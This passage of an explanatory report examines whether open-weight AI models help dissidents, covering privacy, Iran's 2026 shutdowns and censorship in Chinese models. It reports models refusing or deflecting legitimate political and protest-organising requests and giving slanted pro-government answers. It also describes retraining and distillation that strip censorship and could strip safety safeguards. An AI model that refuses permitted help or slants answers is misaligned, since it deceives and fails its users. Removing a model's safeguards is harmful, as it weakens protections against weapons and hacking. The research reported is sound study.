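| Someone who has put spyware on her laptop | Can read what she types | Can read what she types |
| Police who monitor social media | See the plan when she posts it | See the plan when she posts it |

Downloading the model may leave a trace, because her internet provider can see a connection to a site such as Hugging Face and a transfer of several gigabytes. This doesn't reveal what she later asks the model, and she can avoid the trace by copying the model from a friend's memory stick.

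If the police seize the laptop, a local model may be worse for her than an online chatbot. Programs such as LM Studio save past conversations on the computer. Encrypting the disk protects them only if the laptop is switched off and she can keep the password from the police. Someone who uses a chatbot in a private browser window and logs out may leave no copy of the conversation on the laptop, so the police would need access to her account or the company's help to read it. An Iranian who expects a raid could reasonably prefer a chatbot with American servers to a carelessly set up local model.

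Spyware defeats both methods because it reads the screen and keyboard directly. A local agent can also create a new weakness. When the foundation introduced readers to Clawdbot, an open-source assistant that can organise files, install software and send email, it warned that a badly secured copy could expose the entire computer. When an agent looks something up online, the search also goes over the network, even if the model runs locally.

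A local model does not protect people from surveillance when they spread a plan on social media or gather to protest. In Gladstein's story, the woman gets the word out before dawn, which is probably the most dangerous part of the night. Burma's Ministry of Home Affairs has announced that it monitors social media around the clock. In Delhi, police used facial recognition cameras mounted on vans to scan the crowds at mass youth protests and flag people whose faces matched their databases, as the foundation reported in the twelfth edition of its newsletter (2026).

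Six of the foundation's newsletters from January to August 2026 described governments tracking people through cameras, phone locations, social media and police records, but none of the six reported a government catching a dissident through a chatbot's records. Such cases may exist and stay secret, and more people now discuss their plans with chatbots, so past reports may be a poor guide to the risk. Chat records would be unusually useful to the police because they could reveal a protest and its organisers before anything appeared in public.

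### The Human Rights Foundation's programme

The foundation started its AI programme in early 2025. For the first year it mainly studied how dictatorships use AI and funded people building open-source tools. It also began teaching activists "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it). According to Gladstein's earlier essay, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), the foundation changed direction in late January 2026, when an open-source personal agent called OpenClaw became popular. It decided that the most useful thing it could do was help activists use such agents.

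Its first hackathon, in Austin that same month, paired eight activists with software developers, and the teams built eight tools in 28 hours. The foundation's *Announcing the AI Hack for Freedom Hackathon Winners* (2026) describes the three winning tools:

- Stringer Safety, from a team led by the journalist Anjan Sundaram, lets reporters share their location with trusted contacts and send an alert by pressing one button.
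- Pathos, from the team of the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López, lets people report events in their country and receive small payments in Bitcoin.
- Corruption Disrespector, from the team of Anna Chekhovich of the late Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, finds people, companies and accounts in large sets of documents and maps the links between them.

By the second hackathon, in Nashville in May, the activists could write much of the code themselves. They had just spent three days at an "Agent Camp" in San Diego, where the foundation and the company Finite taught them to run their own agents. The foundation's *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026) lists Tarkus in first place. The Bolivian activist Jhanisse Vaca-Daza's team built it to help people who teach nonviolent protest. The Rwandan activist Anaïse Kanimba's team made Zuka, which lets people publish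 videos behind an invented face and voice. The Afghan entrepreneur Roya Mahboob's team made Roshan, a tutor for girls whose government keeps them out of school. Its lessons are preloaded so that it can work offline.

A third hackathon followed in Washington in September, with $50,000 in prizes. The foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* page also lists a guide to AI for activists, published that month, and six new grants in November.

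There is good evidence that these events took place and that the teams built working software. The foundation names the participants, and National Public Radio covered the Washington hackathon. Soapbox's *Building Zuka*, written by one of the developers, reports that the platform Soapbox built with López in Austin, now called Agora, is "in production". Soapbox won prizes at both of the first two hackathons, so it is not a neutral source.

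The evidence that the tools help activists comes mostly from the foundation itself. Gladstein calls the training revolutionary and says he has watched dozens of leading activists "dramatically scale their work". The foundation says people in Venezuela have earned Bitcoin by sharing images of political prisoners through Pathos, but does not say how many people have done so. Visitors to the AI lounge at its annual conference, the Oslo Freedom Forum, built more than 100 websites in two days, according to *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #10* (2026).

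The most concrete result is a relief fund that went from idea to ten approved grants within a week after an earthquake in Venezuela. Isabelle Hirs of the Rising Tide Foundation, who had attended an Agent Camp, used an agent to build the fund's website and a portal for handling applications. Outsiders could check this, though an experienced charity might have done it in a week without an agent.

The foundation reports how many tools and websites people made, but not how many people use them or how the activists would have done without the training. Those figures matter because in Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment, 45% of the students who received only a free circumvention tool never activated it. Roshan was still in testing when it won its prize, and Mahboob planned to offer it to a network of 2,000 students in Afghanistan.

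The programme is also weaker evidence for open weights than Gladstein's argument implies. Most of the teams in Austin built their tools with Claude Code, which runs on a closed model. Their results therefore suggest that AI is useful to activists, but not that they need open-weight models. Privacy also hardly matters for much of this work, such as an online museum about political prisoners, which is meant to be seen by as many people as possible.

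### Are open weights "the only way"?

Gladstein claims in the November 2026 essay that open weights are the only way a dissident can use AI for research and creative work without leaking information to a regime. He says the same of journalists and people planning to monitor elections. The foundation's own advice to activists is less absolute.

One alternative the foundation recommends is a proxy, a service that sends a user's questions to a closed model together with those of many other people. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* explains that this gives partial anonymity, and that some proxies accept Bitcoin, so the user doesn't have to give bank card details. A proxy would hide the organiser's name from OpenAI, but not the text of her question. If she mentioned the university, the ministry and two of her colleagues, anyone who obtained the text could work out a lot about her.

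Another alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a server designed so that the company running it cannot read what it processes. Since May 2026, the foundation and Finite have let activists choose between a leading closed model, whose developer can read their prompts, and a model in an enclave. In his July essay, Gladstein compares this choice to deciding what to email and what to send through Signal, the encrypted messaging app. He also accepts enclaves as second best if open-weight models do not become the standard.

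The enclave services that the foundation recommends run open-weight models, because an independent company can host a model only if it has the weights. But a developer could in principle put its own closed model in an enclave, and Apple already handles some AI tasks this way on its Private Cloud Compute servers. Gladstein's phrase "the only way" is therefore too strong, though his claim is closer to the truth for ordinary ChatGPT and Claude accounts. Local models still have the advantage that users need not trust anyone else's server. In the thirteenth edition of its newsletter (2026), the foundation tells readers that using an enclave is not the same as running a model on their own device.

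The safest option is often the least capable. Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" but concedes that it is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. This is a serious limitation for people whose only computer is a phone. Laptops can do more, and in August 2026 Meta and Nvidia each released an open-weight model designed to run agents on a personal computer. But the most capable open-weight models still need expensive hardware.

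The woman in Gladstein's story may not need an agent, since a simple chatbot can suggest how to get 500 people past a closed bridge. Gizmodo's *Occupy Wall Street Co-Founder Built an AI App to Help Activists* describes one such chatbot, Outcry, which draws on a library of activist literature. Its maker promises in the micahbornfree newsletter that the local version sends nothing off the user's device. Activists who want "higher intelligence" and worry less about privacy can use the web version.

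## Can people in censored countries get these models and run them?

A protest organiser can keep her questions to a model private only if her computer can run it and she has the file before she needs it. Small models now run on many phones and laptops, while the largest open-weight models need a data centre. People can easily copy the files between devices offline, but they can hardly download them once a government has cut the internet, as Iran's did for much of 2026.

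### How much memory a model needs

To run a model, a computer has to hold the model's weights, or parameters, in working memory. The memory needed in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits each one takes up, divided by eight because a byte has eight bits. A model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 gigabytes (GB). At 16 bits, a common format for published weights, the same model needs 54 GB.

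| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | What can hold it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | An old phone |
| Granite 4.2 8B (IBM) | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A phone with 8 GB of memory |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A computer with 32 GB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Data-centre servers |

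The 4-bit sizes are close to a minimum, and actual downloads can be larger. *Survival LLM*, the website of a free assistant that works offline on home computers, lists downloads of 18 GB for Qwen3.8 27B and 6 GB for Granite 4.2 8B, or five to six bits per parameter. The computer also needs memory for its operating system and the conversation, so the assistant uses Granite on computers with at least 16 GB of memory and Qwen on Macs with at least 32 GB.

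Phones have less memory and storage than computers. A phone needs at least 6 GB of memory to run a model, or 8 GB for one with seven or eight billion parameters, according to *Ваш смартфон може стати ШІ-сервером* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Phone models take up to about 5 GB of storage, answer more slowly than online chatbots, and drain the battery.

A Mac with 128 GB of memory can run Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, an 80 GB download. Kimi K3 would fill the memory of eleven such Macs. A dissident has to reach a model of that size through someone else's server, so such a model is no help when the internet is shut down.

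Memory also limits speed. Most small models use all their weights to produce each token (a fragment of a word), so the computer has to read the whole file from memory every time. An ordinary laptop can read about 100 GB a second, so a 13.5 GB model can produce at most seven tokens a second. That is about as fast as most people read English. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so they run faster.

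Cost is a bigger obstacle than speed. A Mac with 32 GB of memory costs well over $1,000. The minimum wage in Iran is just over $90 a month, according to Iran International's *Iran's internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026), so the computer would cost more than eleven months' pay. Electricity is less of an obstacle for small models. *CrankGPT Is a Hand-Powered Chatbot to Guide You Through the Post-Apocalypse* (Hawking, 2026) describes a chatbot that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and fairly cheap computer, powered by a 20-watt hand crank.

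### What models of each size can do

The smallest models are not much use. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a journalist who ran Llama 3.2 1B on an iPhone 12 and found that it went off on bizarre tangents and made things up constantly. Larger models that run on phones, with several billion parameters, can edit text, suggest ideas and write short answers.

*Survival LLM* tested its own models on 22 questions about first aid and coping with blackouts, using graders who did not know which model had written each answer. Granite 4.2 8B got the main point right on 14 questions, while Qwen3.8 27B and the much larger Nemotron 3.5 Super each got it right on 21. The test is short and the assistant's maker ran it, but a seven-question gap is large. Someone using the smaller model's advice to treat a burn would need to check it first.

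Before answering, the assistant looks up relevant articles in a stored library of medical references, American government guidance and about 930,000 Wikipedia articles, and it shows the user which ones it used. The full library is a 9 GB download. For someone expecting a shutdown, the library may be the most useful part, because the user can read it without trusting the model. Willison has called models on a USB stick a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia", and cites a comparison in which all of English Wikipedia, without images, came to 13.82 GB, slightly less than one popular open-weight model.

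People who run larger models at home disagree about how good they are. Sagrista Selles, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, praises the value of new open models for work at home. The Lurk Report's *Local LLMs are ready for real work* quotes a forum user who warns that newcomers will be disappointed, because Qwen3.6 27B "falls far short of Sonnet, let alone Opus", two of Anthropic's closed models. Both may be right, since a model can be good enough to translate documents or draft leaflets without matching the best closed ones.

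These judgments come from people working mainly in English. Models learn a language from text, and the internet has far more text in Russian than in Persian, and far more in Persian than in Burmese. A small model that writes good English will usually make more mistakes in Persian and may be barely usable in Burmese. Models also tend to be slower in Burmese, because many split a sentence into several times as many tokens as they would in English. A user could translate a question into English and the answer back, but each step can add errors. The largest models work much better in less common languages, but most people cannot run them at home.

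### Getting the file

The Chinese government has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Mirror sites in China carry copies of many of its files, and Alibaba runs its own model library, ModelScope, so Chinese users can easily get official versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. But the authorities can order a Chinese site to delete a version fine-tuned to answer questions about Tiananmen without censorship, so users who want that version may have to use a VPN or get a copy from a friend.

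People also need a program to run the model, and phone users usually get theirs from an app store. Zhang and Sastry list app marketplaces among the points where censors can cut off information completely. In 2017 Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese store to comply with local rules, and it could have to remove apps that run models too. iPhone users in China would then have no easy way to install one. Owners of Android phones and computers can generally install programs from a file, so they depend less on app stores.

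People can share a model on a USB stick without using blocked websites or app stores. A model is an ordinary file, and copying 18 GB takes a few minutes with a fast stick. Iranians moved files this way during the January blackout. In Liberties' *Anxious Observers, Trapped*, a first-hand account from Tehran, a newspaper with no internet asks a writer to bring finished pages on a flash drive.

Copies from strangers are risky because someone may have altered the model to give false answers or hidden malicious code in the program that runs it. Users can check a copy by computing its checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and comparing it with the one the developer published. They need to get the genuine checksum before the internet goes down.

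### Iran's two shutdowns

The Iranian government began the first shutdown on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), which draws on data from three internet-monitoring organisations, reports that the authorities withdrew more than 98% of the country's IPv6 addresses, the newer type of internet address, hours before the main cut. This pushed traffic onto older addresses that their filters could monitor more easily.

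That evening they cut almost everything, including mobile phones, landlines and the National Information Network, a domestic system that keeps Iranian websites and apps running without the global internet. Only about 3% of the Iranian devices that internet monitors can normally reach still responded. With the domestic network down too, people couldn't have downloaded a model even from a server in Tehran.

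Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, domestic apps on the 17th, and wider access on the 27th. By 12 February, traffic was still at 59% of its earlier level.

The second shutdown began on 28 February, hours after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Internet traffic fell by more than 98%, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), but this time the authorities kept the domestic network running. In principle, someone could have put model files on an Iranian server for others to download, although the state might have seen who did so.

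OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that ordinary users began to regain access on 27 May. Most devices could then connect, but traffic was only about 40% of its earlier level. A month later, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with VPNs.

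While millions were offline, the Iranian government kept its supporters connected through "white SIMs", phone cards that bypass the filters. Its spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, said in March, "For those who can carry our voice further, opportunities will be provided." Five days later, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, appeared on American television over Zoom and, when asked why he had internet access, replied, "because I'm the voice of Iranians" (Alimardani, 2026, *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool*).

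ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) studied 97 verified X accounts based in Iran that stayed active. During the worst days of January, 64 of them published 1,368 posts. Between 28 February and 23 April, 90 of them published 40,591. The researchers chose accounts already known for staying online, so these figures show that some people had access but not how many.

The government's "Internet Pro" plan cost about 25 cents per gigabyte, even for blocked sites, so Qwen3.8 27B would have cost $4.50 to download. But the plan was at first limited to 500 customers, who had to prove their identity and show a business licence. Other people in Tehran at times paid around $7.50 per gigabyte, according to OPB. At that price, even the 6 GB Granite file would have cost $45, half the monthly minimum wage. After access returned and prices fell to about $2.25 for 30 GB, the same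 file cost 45 cents.

The time to get a model is between shutdowns. *An AI Chatbot For The Apocalypse* (Williams, 2026) gives the same advice about *Survival LLM*, which needs the internet only during setup. Iranians had about a month between the two shutdowns of 2026, and in late May many feared another shutdown at any moment. American sanctions may also make some services harder for Iranians to reach. People also need a reason to want a model, as the students in Beijing had.

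### What still got through

Some information crossed the border throughout the second shutdown. Radio Zamaneh, a non-profit in Amsterdam, broadcast a nightly programme in Persian on shortwave radio, which is hard to jam. Some other channels could carry large files.

Toosheh sends files through satellite television. The American non-profit NetFreedom Pioneers compresses news, videos and software into a bundle that television receivers process as part of an ordinary channel. Viewers record it on a USB stick and open it with an app on their phone or computer. A member of the group explains in Telkom University's *Stealth Signals Are Bypassing Iran’s Internet Blackout* (2026) that the government cannot log who receives the broadcast, because the dish sends nothing back. Most Iranian households have satellite television even though it is illegal, and a dish and receiver cost less than $50.

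The packages hold between 1 and 5 GB, so a model of Granite's size would need slightly more than one full package and Qwen3.8 27B would need four. When antennas on the ground jam the signal, NetFreedom Pioneers devotes up to 30% of its bandwidth to extra data that lets receivers rebuild missing pieces. At that rate, a 5 GB file takes up about 7 GB of broadcast. Still, a broadcast costs the same however many people record it, and recipients can pass the file on.

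Toosheh is vulnerable to losing its funding. It stopped serving Iran in August 2025 when its US State Department funding ended. NetFreedom Pioneers restarted it thirteen days into the January shutdown, using private donations to cover about $50,000 a month. The group told AFP that Toosheh had about three million active users in Iran in 2025, and between "thousands" and "hundreds of thousands" since the January shutdown (*How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout*, The Star). The range is wide because a broadcaster cannot count its audience, and nobody outside the group seems to have checked it.

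Psiphon needs at least a weak internet connection. It had up to six million daily users in Iran before the war and fewer than 100,000 in March. Its Conduit software lets volunteers abroad share their internet connection with people behind a firewall. The first version of Psiphon worked in much the same way, but the two people had to know each other. Psiphon says the shutdown taught it to rely on ordinary people, including the diaspora, as well as on technology. Conduit gives censors many more addresses to block, but it cannot help a phone with no route out of the country.

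According to digimpactlab's *Iran Digital Pulse*, Iran's government left Google's services reachable after 28 February because its own technology industry depended on them. Programmers inside the country used that access to build free circumvention tools. Filterwatch had seen no full return of Google's services in the first week of the shutdown, so access may have opened or widened later.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives users a full connection that bypasses Iranian networks. Iran had roughly 50,000 terminals, and Starlink waived its fees there in January. At a typical 100 megabits per second, a terminal's owner could download an 18 GB model in 24 minutes and then copy it for a whole neighbourhood.

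Few people had that chance. Filterwatch describes owners sharing their connection with friends over the domestic network, which could multiply a terminal's reach by up to 20. If every terminal had served 20 people, they would have reached a million people, about 1% of the population. The black-market price of a terminal rose from about $2,000 to as high as $4,000. Police can also look for the signal a terminal sends out, and Amnesty International received reports of raids on homes and arrests. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) notes that using Starlink carries a sentence of up to two years.

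Accounts differ on whether jamming Starlink worked. The AFP report in Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026) says Iran neutralised Starlink during the January protests. Analysts quoted by WYSU (2026) at the time said jamming had mixed success, and Filterwatch found that terminals connected thousands of people that month. Jamming only in particular cities would explain both accounts. Over two days in early March, Filterwatch saw no direct jamming of Starlink.

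### Did anyone use offline models?

There is almost no public evidence that Iranians used or shared offline models during the shutdowns. The clearest mention is in AI-Radar's unsigned summary *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives*, which calls two open-weight models, Gemma3 12B and Qwen3 8B, a valuable resource for people cut off from the internet. Quantized to 4 bits, they need about 6 GB and 4 GB, so many laptops could run them. But the summary names no one who ran them and gives no numbers or source, so it is weak evidence of use.

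More careful accounts do not mention offline models. Filterwatch's report on the first week of the wartime shutdown covers messaging apps, Starlink and the volunteers who install tools for their neighbours, and recommends ways to prepare for future shutdowns, but does not mention language models. Neither does AFP's survey of how information still circulated. NetFreedom Pioneers' list of what Toosheh sent includes first-aid tutorials, news from BBC Persian and anti-surveillance software, but no AI model.

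Some people may still have run models offline. Researchers had no way to count them, and the users had no easy way to tell the outside world and good reason to keep quiet. But if offline models had mattered to many people, the volunteers would probably have asked for them, and they asked instead for connections, working VPNs and trustworthy tools. AI-Radar also reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek stayed reachable for more than 400 hours of one blackout, apparently January's. If so, some Iranians could still ask an online chatbot questions when they could not open a foreign newspaper.

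The same volunteers could distribute models. In a survey about the shutdown of June 2025, 76% of respondents said they had helped others, for example by recommending tools or setting them up. Delta Chat, a messaging app with servers inside Iran, had perhaps a million accounts there in March 2026 and lets users share files. Volunteers could store models and their checksums before the next shutdown. They may have to hurry, because a new draft bill would restrict access further, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

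Developers had the clearest use for an offline model. *Disconnected in Iran*, by an Iranian product designer, describes losing clients and projects when GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and other online services became unreachable in January. In May the newspaper Shargh reported that programmers could no longer rely on AI coding assistants either. A downloaded model would have kept helping them write code, but it would not have let them send their work to clients abroad.

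### What an offline model cannot supply

People in a shutdown mostly want to know what is happening, but a model downloaded before the war had no information about it. The strikes of 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a model asked the next day who led the country would probably have named him. People could not have used it to find out which districts were under attack, which hospitals were open or whether a video of a protest was genuine. An offline model may also answer such questions confidently, without any warning that its information is old.

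Users can partly fix this by giving the model recent documents. Someone who records a Toosheh package could ask a model to summarise the reports in it, or translate an English one into Persian. The news still has to arrive through Toosheh or radio, and people who receive it can read or listen to it without a model, so the model would help most with long documents and foreign languages.

An open-weight model also cannot replace contact with other people. It cannot tell a protest organiser whether anyone else is coming, or send people abroad a video of a shooting. Delta Chat worked in March for messages within Iran. Small radios that pass messages from one to the next also work without the internet, but DW warns that the police can trace their signals.

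Many people relied on landlines and expensive calling cards to speak to relatives abroad. Radio Zamaneh's director, Rieneke van Santen, told AFP that a 60-minute card could run out in eight minutes, and that callers mostly wanted to tell their families they had survived the bombing.

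## Are the downloadable models themselves censored?

A model that keeps working during a shutdown is of limited use to a dissident if its developer trained it to repeat the official line. This is a practical worry because many of the best open-weight models come from China. Fortune (2026) reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's. NIST, the US standards agency, found that one Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat another, GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable at hacking tasks.

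Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services to produce content that incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, found no provision specifically about publishing weights. But companies must register a service before they launch it. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. A company that uses the same model for its Chinese chatbot and its public download therefore has a reason to train the censorship into the weights.

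### Filters and weights

A chatbot can be censored in two ways. The developer can train the model to refuse a question or give the official answer, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that behaviour too. The company that hosts the chatbot can also check questions and answers with separate software, which stays on its servers.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) use the form of a refusal to infer its likely source. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many different questions, probably comes from a filter, while a refusal worded for the particular question probably comes from training.

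A more direct test is to compare a downloaded model with the same model in its developer's chatbot. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, 10,030 questions about Chinese politics and counted only 13 clear refusals. Alibaba's web chatbot censored the same model much more strictly, so people who downloaded QwQ avoided most of the censorship.

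DeepSeek's R1 was different because its censorship was in the weights. To find out how much it censored, Naseh and colleagues drew up a list of 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of these and refused to answer the rest.

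The researchers had picked those questions for being censored, so they could not use them to measure how often R1 censored a topic. They wrote 30 new questions on each topic instead. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine.

Naseh and colleagues also translated the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Persian. The English figure was 100% by design, so it isn't evidence that R1 censored English more than Chinese. An Iranian asking R1 about China in Persian would still have encountered a lot of Chinese censorship.

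Censorship varied even between models from the same company. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in making R1, censored about 13% of the same questions. R1 did not censor when the researchers asked it to translate or summarise banned material, including the deleted articles, so an activist could have used it to read a report that it would not have discussed.

### What newer models withhold

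The Chinese models that people download today still withhold a lot, but they vary more. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton compared four Chinese models with five others on 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the questions and the others at most 3%. The answers the Chinese models did give were shorter and less accurate. Pan and Xu caution that comparing different models at one moment cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

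In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a home computer with 32 GB of memory, the same questions in Chinese. The model censored 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions, or 87%. Interpretic also publishes a modified Qwen without the censorship, so it gains from a high figure for the original. It used an unnamed AI model for the grading, and by 1 November no one outside the company had replicated the study, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. The direction of the result fits the academic work, but the exact figure needs another measurement.

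Refusals are only part of the problem. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese and other models hundreds of sensitive questions in five languages for Vals AI, a company that tests models. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Ordinary users may find this harder to deal with, because they can't tell from a fluent official answer that something is missing, as they can from a refusal and as Chinese social media users in Roberts's study could from a deleted post.

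Other tests point the same way:

- Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time.
- CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests.
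- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, compared models' answers with Communist Party talking points. According to NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and few in Spanish or Arabic.

Qwen's 87% and Kimi's 26% can't be compared directly, because Interpretic counted censored answers to sensitive questions, while CAISI counted agreement with particular claims. Figures like these may also become scarcer. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the US Commerce Department in August that CAISI no longer publishes its results on content manipulation by Chinese models.

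Some Chinese models criticise the government freely. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it said yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a test by one individual, found that bias varied widely between models, with Qwen3 32B far less biased than MiniMax M2.7, and suggested that Chinese companies may have some freedom in how much they censor. Users who can't get an American model may therefore benefit from trying several Chinese ones.

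### Criticism and protest

The woman planning a march needs help organising people, the activity Chinese censors have long tried hardest to prevent. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models refuse to give this kind of help. They gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China.

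The researchers then varied how far a request would help people act together, and whether it supported or opposed the government. The first factor affected refusals more than the second. The models were more likely to refuse to help mobilise people, even for a peaceful march in favour of the government. They also refused some requests for criticism that would not help anyone organise. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer who risks punishment for allowing too much may find it safer to refuse broadly. When people asked in Chinese, the models tended to deflect instead of refusing openly.

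A Chinese model is more likely to help the woman if she lives in Bangkok or Tehran than if she lives in Beijing. Noels and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, and models mostly censored figures from their developers' countries.

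Noels and colleagues also looked for what they call soft censorship, where a model answers but leaves out something important, such as a crime someone is accused of. They counted an omission only if most other models mentioned the fact, so they could not detect omissions that most models share. They found that a model usually either refuses to answer or leaves out facts, and seldom does much of both.

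Western models censor too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, mostly American, on 3,600 political prompts about several countries and concluded that most of them censor to some degree.

### The language of the question

American models may also describe China more favorably to people who write in Chinese. Ahmed and colleagues, cited by Noels and colleagues, found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The models did not do this in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

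The likely cause is the models' training data. In a study in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in training data and showed that such text can make a model more favourable to the government. They could not repeat that experiment on closed models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus (Fortune, 2026). These figures do not measure how much more favourable the answers were. Ozerov found a similar effect in current models, with much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones.

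Waight and colleagues also ran 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. Models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favorably when the question was in the local language. An Iranian may therefore get a more favorable account of the Iranian government in Persian than in English, even from a model with no Iranian or Chinese censorship in its training. Users who read some English can ask in both languages and compare the answers.

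### Versions without the censorship

Because the weights are public, other companies can try to train the censorship out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this to R1 in 2025 and published the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. The company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages.

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776, and it censored none of them. They then compared 600 of its answers with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by bypassing its censorship. Two AI judges rated the original R1 more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto. According to one of the judges, he was neither.

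The researchers were testing their own method against Perplexity's, so this comparison is not neutral, and AI judges make mistakes. Perplexity says that R1 1776 kept R1's scores on general benchmarks, but such tests would not detect an invented biography of a dissident. Anyone using the model for an article about Qin would have had to check its answers against another source.

The original R1 gave full answers to 98% of the questions once the researchers got past the censorship, so the model already had the information. Gazzetta, a media research group, tested DeepSeek on workers' rights and also found that it had useful knowledge despite its refusals. Chinese official sources discuss labour law at length, so a model could learn a good deal about it without any banned text.

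Several companies have since modified Qwen models. The table shows what each reported.

| Modified model | Maker | Censored before | Censored after | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | All 10,030 questions, chosen for that reason | 0 | Naseh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Interpretic AI | 98 of 113 questions | 4 of 113 | The maker |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Hirundo | 46.6% of 500 questions, counting bias and propaganda | 4.0% | The maker |
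| Qwen3-Next 80B | Multiverse Computing | Blanket refusals on Chinese political topics | No more blanket refusals | The maker |

Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored* describes a model that answers political questions but still refuses harmful instructions and performs as well as the original. If that is right, developers can remove political censorship while keeping the safeguards against helping with weapons or hacking, though other people could still remove both. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

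Outside checks are less favourable. Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models lean less towards official positions, but that the original lean can return. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who build on Chinese models have struggled to remove the official line. It also found that 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were built on Qwen. Many users may therefore get a Chinese model without knowing it, since an app's developer can rename the model and most users have no reason to ask what it was built on.

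Another option is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The American company CTGT distilled DeepSeek into OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and reported that the censorship did not carry over. It tested this with 152 pairs of prompts, each with one about China and a similar one that did not mention China. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the research covers only one pair of models. CTGT says in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that its training data had no China-sensitive content, so the result is not very surprising.

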